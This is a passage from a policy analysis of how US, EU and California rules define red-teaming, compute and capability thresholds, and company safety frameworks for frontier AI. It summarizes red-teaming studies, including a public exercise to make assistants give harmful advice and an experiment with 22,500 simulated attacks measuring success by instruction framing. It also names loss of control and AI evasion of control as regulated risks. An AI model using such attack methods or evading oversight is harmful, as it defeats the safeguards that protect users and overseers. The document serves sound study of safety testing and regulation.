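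The reporting duty applied to companies developing very large models, at first those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They had to give the government the results of red-team tests based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Until NIST wrote that guidance, they had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication, so a company that had run no such tests would have had no results to report.

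Companies also had to describe what they had done to meet safety objectives, but the reporting duty did not require them to fix anything. The AI critic Gary Marcus, quoted in Defense One (2023), complained that companies only had to share their results "no matter how bad the risks might be". He wanted an approval process like the one for new drugs. In February 2024 the think tank IAPS (2024) urged NIST to recommend giving outside testers "adequate authority to determine the methods and scope" of an evaluation, which would have restored some of the independence that the definition left out. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

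Article 55 of the AI Act is stricter in one respect, because it requires adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks, not just a report of whatever testing took place. But the Act does not define adversarial testing, and its preamble allows testers to be internal or independent outsiders, as appropriate. It does not specify how long they should have or what they should be able to see.

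The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) supplies much of this detail for companies that sign it, although following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Signatories must include "open-ended testing of the model" in their evaluations, to look for unexpected behaviour and find the limits of what the model can do. The same passage lists red-teaming only as one of eight examples of suitable methods, alongside benchmarks and simulations. A separate passage requires companies to test whether their safeguards hold up against people who try to defeat them, so a signatory could hardly avoid adversarial testing. The Code's rules on company security also use "red-teaming" in the older sense of testing networks and physical access.

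The Code's rules on testers are in an appendix, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Internal teams need technical skill and knowledge of the risk in question. Suitable qualifications include a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field. Independent outsiders must also test the model, unless it is about as safe as one that has already passed or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. Testers should have enough time, for example at least 20 business days in most cases. Where appropriate, they should also have access to the model's internal computations and to the version with the fewest safeguards.

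Under the Code, a bad result can stop a release. If the company finds the risks unacceptable, it must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. However, the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, does not define or require red-teaming. Large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. The law lets each developer decide whether those third parties try to break the model or only read a report about it.

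| Text | Who tests | For how long | With what access | What a finding obliges the developer to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order, 2023 (revoked) | Usually a dedicated red team, often with the developer | Not stated | Not stated | Report it, with any safety measures taken |
| EU AI Act | The developer or outsiders | Not stated | Not stated | Document the testing and reduce systemic risks |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer and, with exceptions, independent outsiders | Long enough; 20 business days as an example | Internal computations and the least restricted version, where appropriate | Restrict, withhold or improve the model if the risk fails the developer's own criteria |
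| California's law | Up to the developer | Not stated | Not stated | Follow its own published framework |

### What testers find

None of these texts guarantees that a test will find the dangers that matter. In "Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" (2024), Michael Feffer and several colleagues argued that red-teaming lacked structure and common standards. Later studies have looked more closely at who does the testing and how.

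Critics of in-house testing say that company teams are too uniform and rely on the company's own categories of harm. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes one response, opening the tests to the public. In the autumn of 2024, the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and NIST opened an online exercise to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel adviser make mistakes, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers. Some of the highest scorers then tested office software from four owners at a security conference. A third exercise, organised with a Singaporean government agency, looked for cultural and linguistic bias across nine countries.

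Kennedy and colleagues, some of whom work for the organisers, argue that other governments could copy this model. They do not report how many flaws the participants found or compare them with what company testers would have found, so the paper shows that public exercises are feasible but not that they work better than company testing. The organisers also chose the scenarios in advance, and one of them, a film guide that reveals endings, has little to do with systemic risk. The conference exercise came closest to the older practice, because its participants also had to judge the quality of the official list of risks they were using.

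Many testers start from existing collections of prompts. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse such collections. Twenty treated red-teaming as a search for inputs that make a model fail. Nineteen studied single questions and answers instead of longer conversations. All 22 had a background in computer science, and none had worked with experts from other fields on red-teaming, although several saw a need to. One interviewee pointed out that only a professional could tell whether a model's answer about poison gas was accurate.

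The ten who reused collections mostly adopted the collections' definitions of harm and seldom questioned them. One chose mostly prompts about illegal activity because they seemed more serious than false news about celebrities. Such choices are reasonable, but they determine which harms a test can detect, and a reader who sees only the final score will not know they were made.

These interviews are better evidence about academic research than about the teams at leading companies, because fifteen of the interviewees were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, where much of the testing is confidential. But companies and outside evaluators can use the same public collections, so the narrowness could easily spread to tests that count legally.

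In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how much the instructions to testers matter. They reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated, and found that the instructions differed in thirteen ways. Some only told testers to make the AI behave badly, while others named one kind of harm and defined it in detail.

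The experiment used instructions from five real red-teaming exercises, including ones by Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute. Rewriting each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) and three levels of detail gave 45 versions. An AI model playing the attacker then wrote 100 prompts from each version and used them against five target models, for 22,500 simulated attacks. Another AI judged the answers, of which 20,812 were usable.

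| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Broad, intermediate or very specific harm | 18.3%, 16.1% or 17.3% |
| Short, medium or long text | 18.0%, 14.9% or 19.2% |
| With or without examples | 21.7% or 14.4% |
| With or without a definition of harm | 15.1% or 18.7% |

The kind of harm named in the instructions affected attack success nearly as much as the choice of target model. On average, changing the harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and changing the model by about 1.31. From a starting success rate of 16%, increases of that size would raise the rate to roughly 19% and 20%, respectively. The main patterns also appeared when a more advanced commercial model was included.

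The experiment used no human testers, who might respond differently to instructions. The figures for examples and definitions are the weakest, because these features came with the five original texts and something else in those texts might explain the difference. Wording also doesn't fully explain the effect of the harm, since models may have better safeguards against some harms than others. The practical conclusion still holds. Feffer and colleagues write that an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms that nobody was told to look for, and that nobody can interpret a success rate without seeing the instructions.

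### Is a defined minimum better than none?

The earlier cases suggest that the law will keep the documented exercise and drop the open-ended questioning, much as ethics boards came to check consent forms more thoroughly than they weighed risks. The US order and the AI Act fit this prediction fairly well, since both required companies to report or document their testing, but neither protected the testers' independence or gave them a right to question the company's plans.

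The Code of Practice fits it less well. It requires signatories to do open-ended testing, generally requires outside testers, and gives them substantial access, so a rule can evidently include some open-endedness. But the testing covers only the model. The Code does not require testers to assess whether the company should have trained the model, or whether its criteria for acceptable risk are sound. It comes closest in a passage on "healthy risk culture", which lists people being able to challenge decisions about systemic risk as one possible sign of such a culture.

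Companies and researchers had narrowed red-teaming to a search for bad outputs before the 2023 order defined it, so lawmakers did not cause all of this narrowing. Employers had similarly adopted grievance procedures before the Supreme Court gave them legal weight. In the terms used for the earlier cases, the law has reshaped red-teaming into a narrower duty. It is too early to call the duty hollowed out, because the Commission could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

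Defenders of the legal definitions can reply that even a narrow minimum is better than none. Without one, a company could let a few people try prompts for an afternoon and call that red-teaming. A company that signs the Code has to tell the EU's AI Office how it ran its tests and what access the testers had. If no outsider took part, it has to justify that. Requiring open-ended criticism of company strategy might also achieve little. A commander who sets up a red team usually wants to hear its objections, but a company required by law to criticise its own plans could just write a memo to satisfy an inspector.

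This reply is mostly convincing, provided that nobody treats meeting the minimum as proof of safety. Companies may come to regard 20 business days as the normal length of a test, even when a new kind of model needs longer. A well-documented test may also miss a danger because its instructions did not mention it. Companies can guard against this by testing for harms beyond their planned list. A sample framework from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, covers open-ended red-teaming separately from its standards for ordinary evaluations.

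Disclosure would also help. The Code requires companies to describe their tests and to give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The office would learn very little from five samples of an exercise with thousands of attacks, though it can ask for more. It could use the instructions companies gave their testers to see which harms nobody had looked for, but the Code does not expressly require companies to hand those over.

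## Compute and dangerous-capability thresholds, 2023 to 2026

The AI Act requires adversarial testing only for the most powerful general-purpose models, so officials need a way to identify them. Lawmakers in Brussels and California both start from the amount of computation used in training. Safety researchers also proposed thresholds based on what a model can do. Legislators wrote numerical compute thresholds into law but left capability thresholds largely to developers.

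### Where 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ came from

President Biden's 2023 order told the Secretary of Commerce to define which models developers had to report, and set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations until then. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), no known model had crossed that threshold by the end of 2024. The order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

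EU negotiators were working on their own rules for general-purpose models in the same months. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, says the order's threshold became a benchmark for them. They set theirs ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the EU threshold covered the best models already on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the aim is to single out "the most advanced models".

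Each number is a clear line somewhere along a continuum, like the 14-day limit on embryo research. Neither seems to come from a calculation of risk.

California first tried to set a training threshold of 10²⁶ operations in SB 1047, a 2024 bill covering models that also cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, warning that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". A year later he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which uses the same compute threshold.

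Under SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), every developer above the threshold must report serious incidents, among other duties. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, ended up with the same two criteria.

The European Commission can change the EU threshold without a new statute, through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that Parliament or the member states can block. *Article 51*, as reproduced by the Commission, requires it to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as those above. A provider above the threshold can contest its classification by showing that the model's capabilities pose no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's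 *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

In California, only the Legislature can change the threshold. The state's Department of Technology must advise the Legislature every year on whether to do so, starting by 1 January 2027. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have had the attorney general propose legislation if smaller developers came to pose a catastrophic risk, but the final text omits this.

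### Estimating a model's training computation

A simple formula gives a good estimate for most language models:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

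Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released in 2024, is close to this size. The EU's threshold covers such a model, but California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations does not. With the same training data, the developer would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach that threshold.

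Training on this scale is hard to hide. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that an Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that speed, the example model would occupy 19,000 of these chips for ten weeks. Chips rarely run at full speed, so the training would take longer in practice, and a company renting out the chips would know about it.

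The laws differ on which compute counts toward the threshold. The AI Act's preamble includes fine-tuning, which adapts a model after its main training run, and the generation of synthetic training data. California's law counts the original run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, but does not mention synthetic data. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only the main run, because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% more compute and other companies might repeat it many times. Since then, developers have greatly increased the compute they use for reinforcement learning, so the broader counts now look more sensible.

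### Why computation is only a first filter

Heim and Koessler recommended compute thresholds because compute correlates with capability, is easy to calculate and is available before training starts, when there is no model to test. They did not claim that compute measures danger. In their proposal, crossing the threshold should lead to notification and closer testing, and the test results should then determine the safeguards. They found that both the AI Act and the US order mostly used compute thresholds in this way. By the standards used for the earlier cases, the EU adopted the idea.

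Computation is only loosely linked to danger, and the link is weakening. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a model's capabilities are an imperfect guide to risk, and that computation is an even less direct one.

Distillation weakens the link between compute and capability because it lets a developer train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing an existing model can cut the computation needed by up to a factor of ten. A model that would have taken 2 × 10²⁶ operations might then take only 2 × 10²⁵, well below California's threshold. An earlier version of New York's bill explicitly covered distilled models. Legislators removed the reference, and CSIS suggests they probably did so because other techniques could also produce small but powerful models.

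Developers can also use more computation after training, for example by letting a model reason for longer. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount per answer can typically make up for a hundredfold reduction in training computation. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, below both thresholds, might then perform like one trained with 5 × 10²⁶, above both. The estimate is rough because it comes from experiments designed for other purposes. Since every answer requires the extra computation, serving millions of customers this way would be expensive, but the cost would matter less to an attacker who needs only a few very good answers. Yet *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold regime attaches any duty to computation used after training.

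Heim and Koessler reply that deliberate evasion is difficult, because a developer who cuts computation generally gets a weaker model. They say algorithms improve gradually across the field, so regulators can keep up by updating the threshold. This is a fair answer to the charge that companies will cheat, but it does not address a dangerous model that falls below the threshold because its developer, with no intent to evade the rule, found a way to train it with less computation.

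After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised against a threshold based on training computation alone, because better algorithms quickly make a fixed number outdated, different types of model need very different amounts of computation, and the number does not reflect how many people use a model. The report concluded that such a threshold might work best as an "initial filter" for finding developers who deserve closer scrutiny.

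The California report also cautioned against thresholds based on company size, because small companies can build influential models. SB 53 nonetheless uses both computation and revenue in its thresholds. The Legislature wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged in the statute that their models might eventually pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

Outside estimates of how many companies SB 53 covers differ. Using Epoch AI's estimates, CSIS counted three models above 10²⁶ in May 2026, from xAI and OpenAI. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the number of companies at about five to eight. The higher count is more plausible, because Epoch AI can count only the models it has estimates for, and leading developers seldom publish their figures.

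Regulators have a similar problem because compute rules rely on figures that developers report themselves, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes. Bommasani and colleagues cite the study of null compliance with New York City's hiring law as a warning about rules whose scope only the regulated company can determine. Whether a compute threshold applies is easier to verify than whether the hiring law does, since data centres keep records that an investigator could check. In the EU, a provider that crosses the threshold must also notify the Commission.

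### Why the EU number has not changed

By 2024 the computation used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year, according to Heim and Koessler. At that rate it rises from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations in about 20 months. A threshold meant for the most advanced models of 2023 was therefore bound to cover many ordinary ones before long, and about 20 models had crossed it by the end of 2024.

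Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) reported that France and Germany pressed the Commission to raise the threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who helped lead the drafting of the Code of Practice, also supported a revision. The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold but not work on other criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the coming months. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in late July, days before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

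California is an even clearer example of a threshold remaining in use after its source was withdrawn. In September 2025, the state enacted the stopgap figure from the 2023 order. By then the order had been revoked, and the governor's own advisers had described the figure's defects three months earlier.

The history of the 14-day rule suggested that a simple number would outlast its original rationale, and so far both compute thresholds have. But three years is a short test, and the thresholds are still partly useful, because they exclude nearly all software companies and include those that spend the most on training. The EU threshold may also have survived because there are good arguments for moving it in either direction. It could be lowered to keep covering equally capable models as algorithms become more efficient, or raised if experience shows that models just above it pose little risk.

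### How capability thresholds entered law

In May 2023 Toby Shevlane and colleagues at AI companies, universities and research institutes proposed in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities such as hacking and deception. The results would help developers decide whether to continue training a model, whether to release it and how to protect it from theft. Later that year Anthropic and METR promoted policies that linked specific capability levels to specific safeguards, such as stronger protection against theft and misuse.

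At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. According to CSIS, twenty companies have signed these commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had published frameworks.

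The EU's Code of Practice turned dangerous-capability thresholds into "risk tiers". For each of four risks, a signatory must define measurable tiers based at least partly on capabilities, including at least one that its model has not reached. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists the risks as weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company chooses where each tier begins but must justify its choice to the EU's AI Office.

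SB 53 requires less. A large developer must describe its approach to "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but the statute does not limit how high these thresholds can be or require them to be measurable. The developer must follow its own framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

The researchers' central claim was that a dangerous capability should trigger stronger safeguards. The Code keeps most of this claim. California turned it into a duty for each developer to publish and follow its own rule.

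### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's legislators did put numbers on the harm they wanted to prevent. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An earlier version that a California State Assembly committee analysed had set the casualty figure at 100.

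| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties", without a number | At least $500 million |
| California SB 53, earlier version | More than 100 | More than $1 billion |
| California SB 53, as enacted | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315, final versions | 50 | $1 billion |
| Michigan HB 4668 (a bill) | 100 | $1 billion |
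| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | No number | No number |

The change from 100 to 50 probably makes little difference, since an engineered disease that could kill 51 people could also kill thousands. The other conditions exclude more cases. Under SB 53, the model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. So if a chatbot gave a thousand people fatal medical advice in separate conversations, the deaths would not count as a catastrophe.

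The Code's definition of a serious incident, which includes a single death, determines what a company must report after the event, while the American figures determine which risks it must prepare for. Comparing the two therefore exaggerates how much stricter the EU rules are. SB 53 also requires a developer to report a single injury if it results from losing control of a model. The EU rules still cover more types of harm, including violations of fundamental rights.

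The American figures set a minimum severity for an outcome but no minimum likelihood. A developer might estimate a one-in-a-thousand or a one-in-ten-million chance that its model will help to kill more than 50 people in a given year, and SB 53 does not define which of these is "material". The companies have not clearly defined how much risk they would accept either. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and no company reached 25% on this measure.

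### From a phrase to a test score

A developer has to turn a phrase such as "expert-level assistance" into something it can measure. Suppose a company decides that a model is too dangerous to release without extra safeguards if the model gives significant help to people with basic biology training who want to make a weapon. The company recruits 40 people with that level of training for a trial. Half write a plan using only the internet, and the other half can also use the model. Experts mark the plans out of 100. The internet group averages 25 and the model group 50.

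The model has crossed the threshold if the company defines "significant" as a gain of 20 points, but not if it requires the score to triple.

The trial is also small. If individual scores in each group have a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% confidence interval for the true gain runs from about 9 to 41 points. A company with a threshold of 35 points could report that the average gain of 25 was safely below it. A more cautious company would add the safeguards because it could not rule out a gain of 35.

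Before the trial starts, the company also has to choose between biology students and experienced technicians, and between written plans and practical work on a harmless substitute. It has to decide how much time to give the participants, and whether to test the public version of the model, which may refuse to help, or one without safeguards. The internet-only group is a natural comparison in California, because SB 53 excludes information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from other sources. A written quiz would be cheaper than a trial, but someone would then have to guess which score corresponds to real help with a weapon.

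Anthropic faced this uncertainty in May 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. It had not concluded that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but its tests could no longer clearly rule this out. The company's policy already provided for this precaution. Many frameworks would not have made clear what to do. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often define their thresholds with words like "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions.

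### Thresholds that developers changed

Developers have revised their thresholds repeatedly. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the lower two of the four risk levels in its framework, keeping only "high" and "critical", which call for safeguards. It also removed persuasion from the capabilities the framework tracks, saying it would address that risk through its rules for users and for model behaviour. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025.

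The law now limits the effect of OpenAI's decision in Europe but not in California. OpenAI and Google have both signed the Code of Practice, which requires them to assess harmful manipulation even if their own frameworks do not cover it. California's SB 53 does not include manipulation among its catastrophic risks.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and separated the measures it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should adopt. One reason it gave was that its capability thresholds had proved more ambiguous than expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the available tests could not establish whether they had passed it. The trial above shows that this is a real scientific problem, although the company also had a commercial interest in more flexible rules.

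Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. They argue that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat without a record of the changes and the reasons for them. Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together. SB 53 partly addresses the lack of explanations. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve either.

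The earlier cases also suggested that where a rule's line depends on judgement, the organisations it binds will set that line. This is largely true of capability thresholds. The Code of Practice is a partial exception, because it names the risks and requires measurable tiers. The US government has also acted on its own judgement of a capability. In June 2026, after reports that Anthropic's Mythos model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help, the government used export controls to block foreigners' access to Mythos and a related model, Fable. It had published no threshold for this, so developers could not have planned around one.

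Legislators could set capability thresholds themselves, much as US officials listed dangerous microbes. They would have to choose particular tests and scores, which might become outdated as those lists did. Bommasani and colleagues considered it an open question which risk evaluations are trustworthy enough, and suggested that testing by government institutes might provide some guidance. Until it does, developers will write most capability thresholds and be the first to interpret them, as OpenAI was in the 2026 dispute over its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

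## Company safety frameworks, 2023 to 2026: voluntary promises become enforceable

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was the first public test of whether a developer must obey its own frontier AI framework, the document it publishes to explain how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework.

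These frameworks were voluntary, and a company that broke or rewrote one risked little more than bad publicity. Six of the companies that promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not done so when Stelling and colleagues checked. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine the largest developers for breaking their own frameworks.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

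California's first attempt, SB 1047, went beyond holding companies to their promises. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and asked three scholars to advise the state on what to do instead: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their working group published its final report in June 2025.

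Bommasani and colleagues called the approach in their report "trust but verify". They argued that companies have much of the relevant expertise, so the state should rely on them to describe their safety practices, following clear standards that policymakers develop. Independent mechanisms should then check those descriptions. Their argument drew partly on the history of tobacco, in which companies distorted public understanding despite the available evidence. "Transparency alone is insufficient", they warned, in a passage that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, quoted against the law that followed.

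The report did not endorse any bill. But State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, already had a narrower bill, SB 53, before the Legislature to protect whistleblowers and start planning a public computing cluster. In July 2025, about three weeks after the report came out, Wiener added transparency duties to the bill. Newsom signed it that September.

| Recommendation in the California report | What SB 53 requires |
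|---|---|
| Companies disclose their safety practices and tests | Large developers publish a framework, and the results of their risk assessments |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Protection for staff who work on risk, and an anonymous reporting channel at large developers |
| A system for reporting harmful events | Developers report critical safety incidents to the state |
| Third-party evaluation, with legal protection ("safe harbors") for the evaluators | Large developers describe how they use third parties; no safe harbor |
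| Independent checks on companies' claims | No audits or routine inspections |

SB 53 therefore adopted the report's advice on transparency and dropped most of its advice on verification. SB 1047's duty of care disappeared too.

The industry also helped shape the law. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, describes it as formalising practices "that responsible labs already voluntarily follow". As in the theory of legal endogeneity, companies developed the practices first and lawmakers then wrote them into law. However, California's lawmakers knowingly left out further measures that an independent report had recommended.

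New York's RAISE Act at first went further than California's law. The version that ARI describes required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the act close to California's law. According to Kodama and Chen, New York still requires more detailed frameworks than California, and it requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. Illinois has adopted a similar law, SB 315. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2025 that legislators in both states were considering annual outside audits.

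### How SB 53 makes a promise binding

A large developer first writes its framework. The statute lists subjects the framework must cover, including how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, works with third parties, protects its models from theft and responds to incidents. It mostly lets the company decide what the framework says about each subject.

Suppose a company promises on its website that outside experts will test the safeguards of any model with dangerous hacking abilities for at least ten working days before release. No official has to approve the promise, but the company is now legally bound to keep it. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators took part, so readers can compare the promise with what happened.

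If the company releases such a model after only five days of outside testing, it has broken its framework. Only the attorney general can sue, and the civil penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The same maximum applies if the company fails to publish a required document or makes a misleading statement about its compliance.

The company may also change the promise. It has 30 days to publish a material change, so it could apparently adopt a five-day rule, release the model under it, and tell the public weeks later.

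Whistleblowers partly make up for the lack of inspections. Kodama and Chen explain that California law protects employees from retaliation for telling a government agency that their employer has violated its published framework, if they have reasonable cause to believe it. A company that tested for five days but reported ten could hide this only if everyone who knew stayed silent.

### The incentive to promise less

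The company in the example could have written that outside experts "may" test its safeguards "as appropriate", and then skipped the test without breaking its framework. SB 53 therefore creates the most legal risk for developers that make the most precise commitments, because each commitment gives them another way to violate the law. A developer that makes no precise commitments only has to publish its document and keep it updated.

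The fine alone gives a company little reason to write vaguely. Every company subject to it has more than $500 million in annual revenue, so $1 million is less than one day's revenue. An investigation or headlines about a broken safety promise would probably worry the company's lawyers more, and a vague promise makes those easier to avoid too.

Companies still have reasons to write substantive frameworks. ARI says nothing in SB 53 stops a company from writing, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant, but few companies would want customers and employees to read that. Legislators might also respond to empty frameworks with a stricter law. And developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice have to define measurable risk tiers even if California doesn't require it.

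If the incentive is strong, frameworks should have become vaguer as they gained legal force. The best baseline for checking this is a December 2025 study in which Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve frameworks.

Each framework received a score on each of 65 criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. "We may consider" earned less than "we will". The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. Anthropic's group scores of 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%, for instance, average 34%.

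| Framework | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best commitment on every criterion, combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

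The last row gives the score a company would get by copying the best existing commitment on each criterion. That score is 54%, three times the median, so the low scores don't simply mean that the benchmark is impossible to meet. The gap between the two is widest in governance, where banks and airlines already have established practices, such as internal audit, that AI companies could follow. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and none promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. The score in the last row is lowest for risk analysis, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do it well for AI.

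The scores measure companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct, so a cautious company with a short document can score below a careless company with a long one. The scoring also involves judgement, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Even so, Stelling and colleagues make a strong case that these documents are better suited to a company's internal use than to holding it accountable. They also observe that what counts as a violation under SB 53 "remains legally unclear".

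Two companies revised their frameworks during the scoring, and both documents became less specific. xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to having outside red teams test its safeguards. The August version dropped that commitment and said that xAI "may" give outside teams access to some information. It also changed a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately in some situations to something the company "may" do.

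Google DeepMind's earlier framework defined one threshold partly as AI that doubled the pace of AI research compared with 2020–2024. The September 2025 version refers only to a substantial acceleration over "historical rates". It also replaces the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function".

These changes fit the prediction, but both came before Newsom signed SB 53. The companies may have been anticipating regulation, or they may have found their first drafts impractical.

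### Separate documents for the law

The clearest change around January 2026 was that two leading developers each split their promises between two documents. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and other legal requirements. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and it sorts models into tiers by capability. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements".

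A reasonable argument for this arrangement is that companies might stop publishing ambitious ideas if every one in a policy could lead to a fine. But it also lets a company put its more demanding promises where the law can't enforce them. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's voluntary policy rather than its compliance document because they found the policy more comprehensive.

When Anthropic rewrote the voluntary policy two months later, it removed one of the most consequential promises in any framework, its commitment to pause development unilaterally if it could not make a model safe enough. Anthropic had said that SB 53 ensured companies could not abandon their transparency practices "quietly", and it did explain this change at length. But the law seems to have had no effect on the decision, because the promise was in the document that Anthropic treats as voluntary.

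OpenAI made a similar separation in May 2026 by publishing a Frontier Governance Framework for California's law and the EU's Code. OpenAI (2026) says the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes internal practices that go beyond legal requirements.

OpenAI's new *Frontier Governance Framework* sets risk tiers for all four risks that the EU's Code names, including harmful manipulation, according to its table of contents. California's SB 53 does not require developers to assess manipulation, but it does require them to comply with their own frameworks, so OpenAI may have made its promise to assess manipulation enforceable there too.

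The evidence for a general retreat is mixed. Two companies made their wording vaguer before the law applied. Two others wrote separate compliance documents because of the law, and Europe's stricter requirements seem to have kept at least one of these fairly specific. Scoring the 2026 documents with SaferAI's method, which was designed to track changes over time, would be a better test than these four cases.

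### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

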